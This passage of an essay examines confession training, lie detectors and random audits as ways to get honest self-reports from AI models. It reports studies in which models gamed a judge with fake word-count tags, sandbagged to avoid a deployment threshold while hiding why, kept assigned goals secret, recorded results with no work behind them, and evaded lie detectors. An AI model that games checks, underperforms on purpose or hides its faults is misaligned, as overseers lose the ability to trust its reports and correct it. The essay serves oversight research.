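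*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. It argues that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose an honest solution to a hard problem passes the tests 10 per cent of the time and a trick passes 50 per cent, so training favours the trick. In the report, denying the trick might also succeed 50 per cent of the time, but the model can instead show exactly how the trick worked, which the judge can easily confirm. If this convinces the judge more than half the time, training favours admitting the trick.

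One experiment supports the argument. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI reports that, across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all runs, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22 per cent if the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of runs, and about 9 per cent if it misbehaved in half of them.

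OpenAI says almost all the misses came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues describe a later training run that did worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit, the fact an overseer would most want to know. Confessions also follow a fixed structure, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

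Training a model to be honest about small things can make it more honest about larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it goals, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goals secret. When asked directly, the original model denied having such a goal, while the retrained one almost always admitted it. The retrained model falsely claimed to have one at most 1 per cent of the time.

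The retrained model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. It also had those goals in its written instructions, so the experiment can't show whether a model would admit to a goal it had acquired during training.

### When a confession costs nothing

Courts trust statements against interest because the speaker stands to lose by making them. In OpenAI's confessions, the model loses nothing by admitting a fault, and it earns a reward if the judge grading the confession accepts the admission. An overseer therefore has to measure how accurate confessions are, as with any other method.

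Measured that way, they can still be valuable. In the case where the model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs and hides it in 4.4 per cent of all runs, 844 of every 1,000 runs come with a clean report, assuming the model never confesses falsely. The model misbehaved in 44 of those 844, so a clean report lowers the chance that it misbehaved from 20 to about 5 per cent.

That calculation may not hold for faults the judge can't find. Even a weak judge can check a sentence marked "(12)" once the model points to it. But suppose the model has tampered with a measurement in some complicated way, and the judge misunderstands and rejects 5 per cent of honest explanations but notices only 1 per cent of omissions. The model is then rewarded 95 per cent of the time if it explains what it did and 99 per cent of the time if it stays silent, so training favours silence. The threat of a perjury charge has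 the same weakness, because it deters only lies that somebody might discover.

The reasoning in *Williamson* also applies. If a report admits that the model broke one instruction and says it followed the other nine, the admission is no reason to believe the rest, especially after training, when the model may have learned that one small admission satisfies the judge.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats an agent's admission, corroborated by a matching gap in its file-access record, as the strongest evidence that it gamed a task. But of the 63 upheld cases from two models in the paper's detailed results, only three rested on the agent's own admission, so an overseer who waited for admissions would have missed most of these cases. In 55 of the others, the agent had written down a required result with no computation or source behind it.

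### Keeping some checks out of training

The two rewards can easily become linked. Suppose a company rejects every repair for which the model admits on the form that it edited a test, and the developer trains the next version on which repairs customers accepted. Admissions then lower the model's reward for the main job. The company should still act on the information in the form, but it should ask the developer to keep its decisions to accept or reject repairs out of the training data.

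*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two more thoroughly. It puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change how the model does its job.

Courts also struggle to keep experts independent of the people who pay them. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* favours giving experts a duty to the court or using neutral panels of scientists, but points out that the money must then come from someone with no stake in the outcome. Whoever scores a model's honesty should likewise be independent of the people who want to release the model.

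Random audits against the truth can work during training if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a misleading report earns an extra reward g when nobody audits it and costs a penalty P when an audit exposes it. If audits expose a share a of such reports, the expected gain from misleading is

(1 − a)g − aP.

With a at 5 per cent, P must be more than 19 times g for honesty to score better on average. If the auditors miss half the false reports they check, P must be more than 39 times g. Rare, very large penalties can make training unstable, so it is better to train on planted faults, where the developer knows the truth and can check every report. The planted faults have to look like real ones, or the model may learn to be honest only about those. Audits should also be random, because if auditors pick only reports that look suspicious, the model will learn to avoid looking suspicious.

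Some checks should have no influence on training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that using a lie detector in training can produce an honest model or one that evades the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. They recommend additional monitoring, kept out of training, to find out which has happened. Even this monitoring becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to choose between models, because a good result picked from several is more likely to be due to chance.

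The company with the billing agent could keep its own set of 300 faults that no developer has seen, and compare each new version's forms with what the agent did. It should record how often reviewers approve a wrong repair as well as how often they approve any repair, because the rate of wrong approvals revealed the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Once the developer has seen the faults or adjusted a model in response to the results, the company needs a new set.
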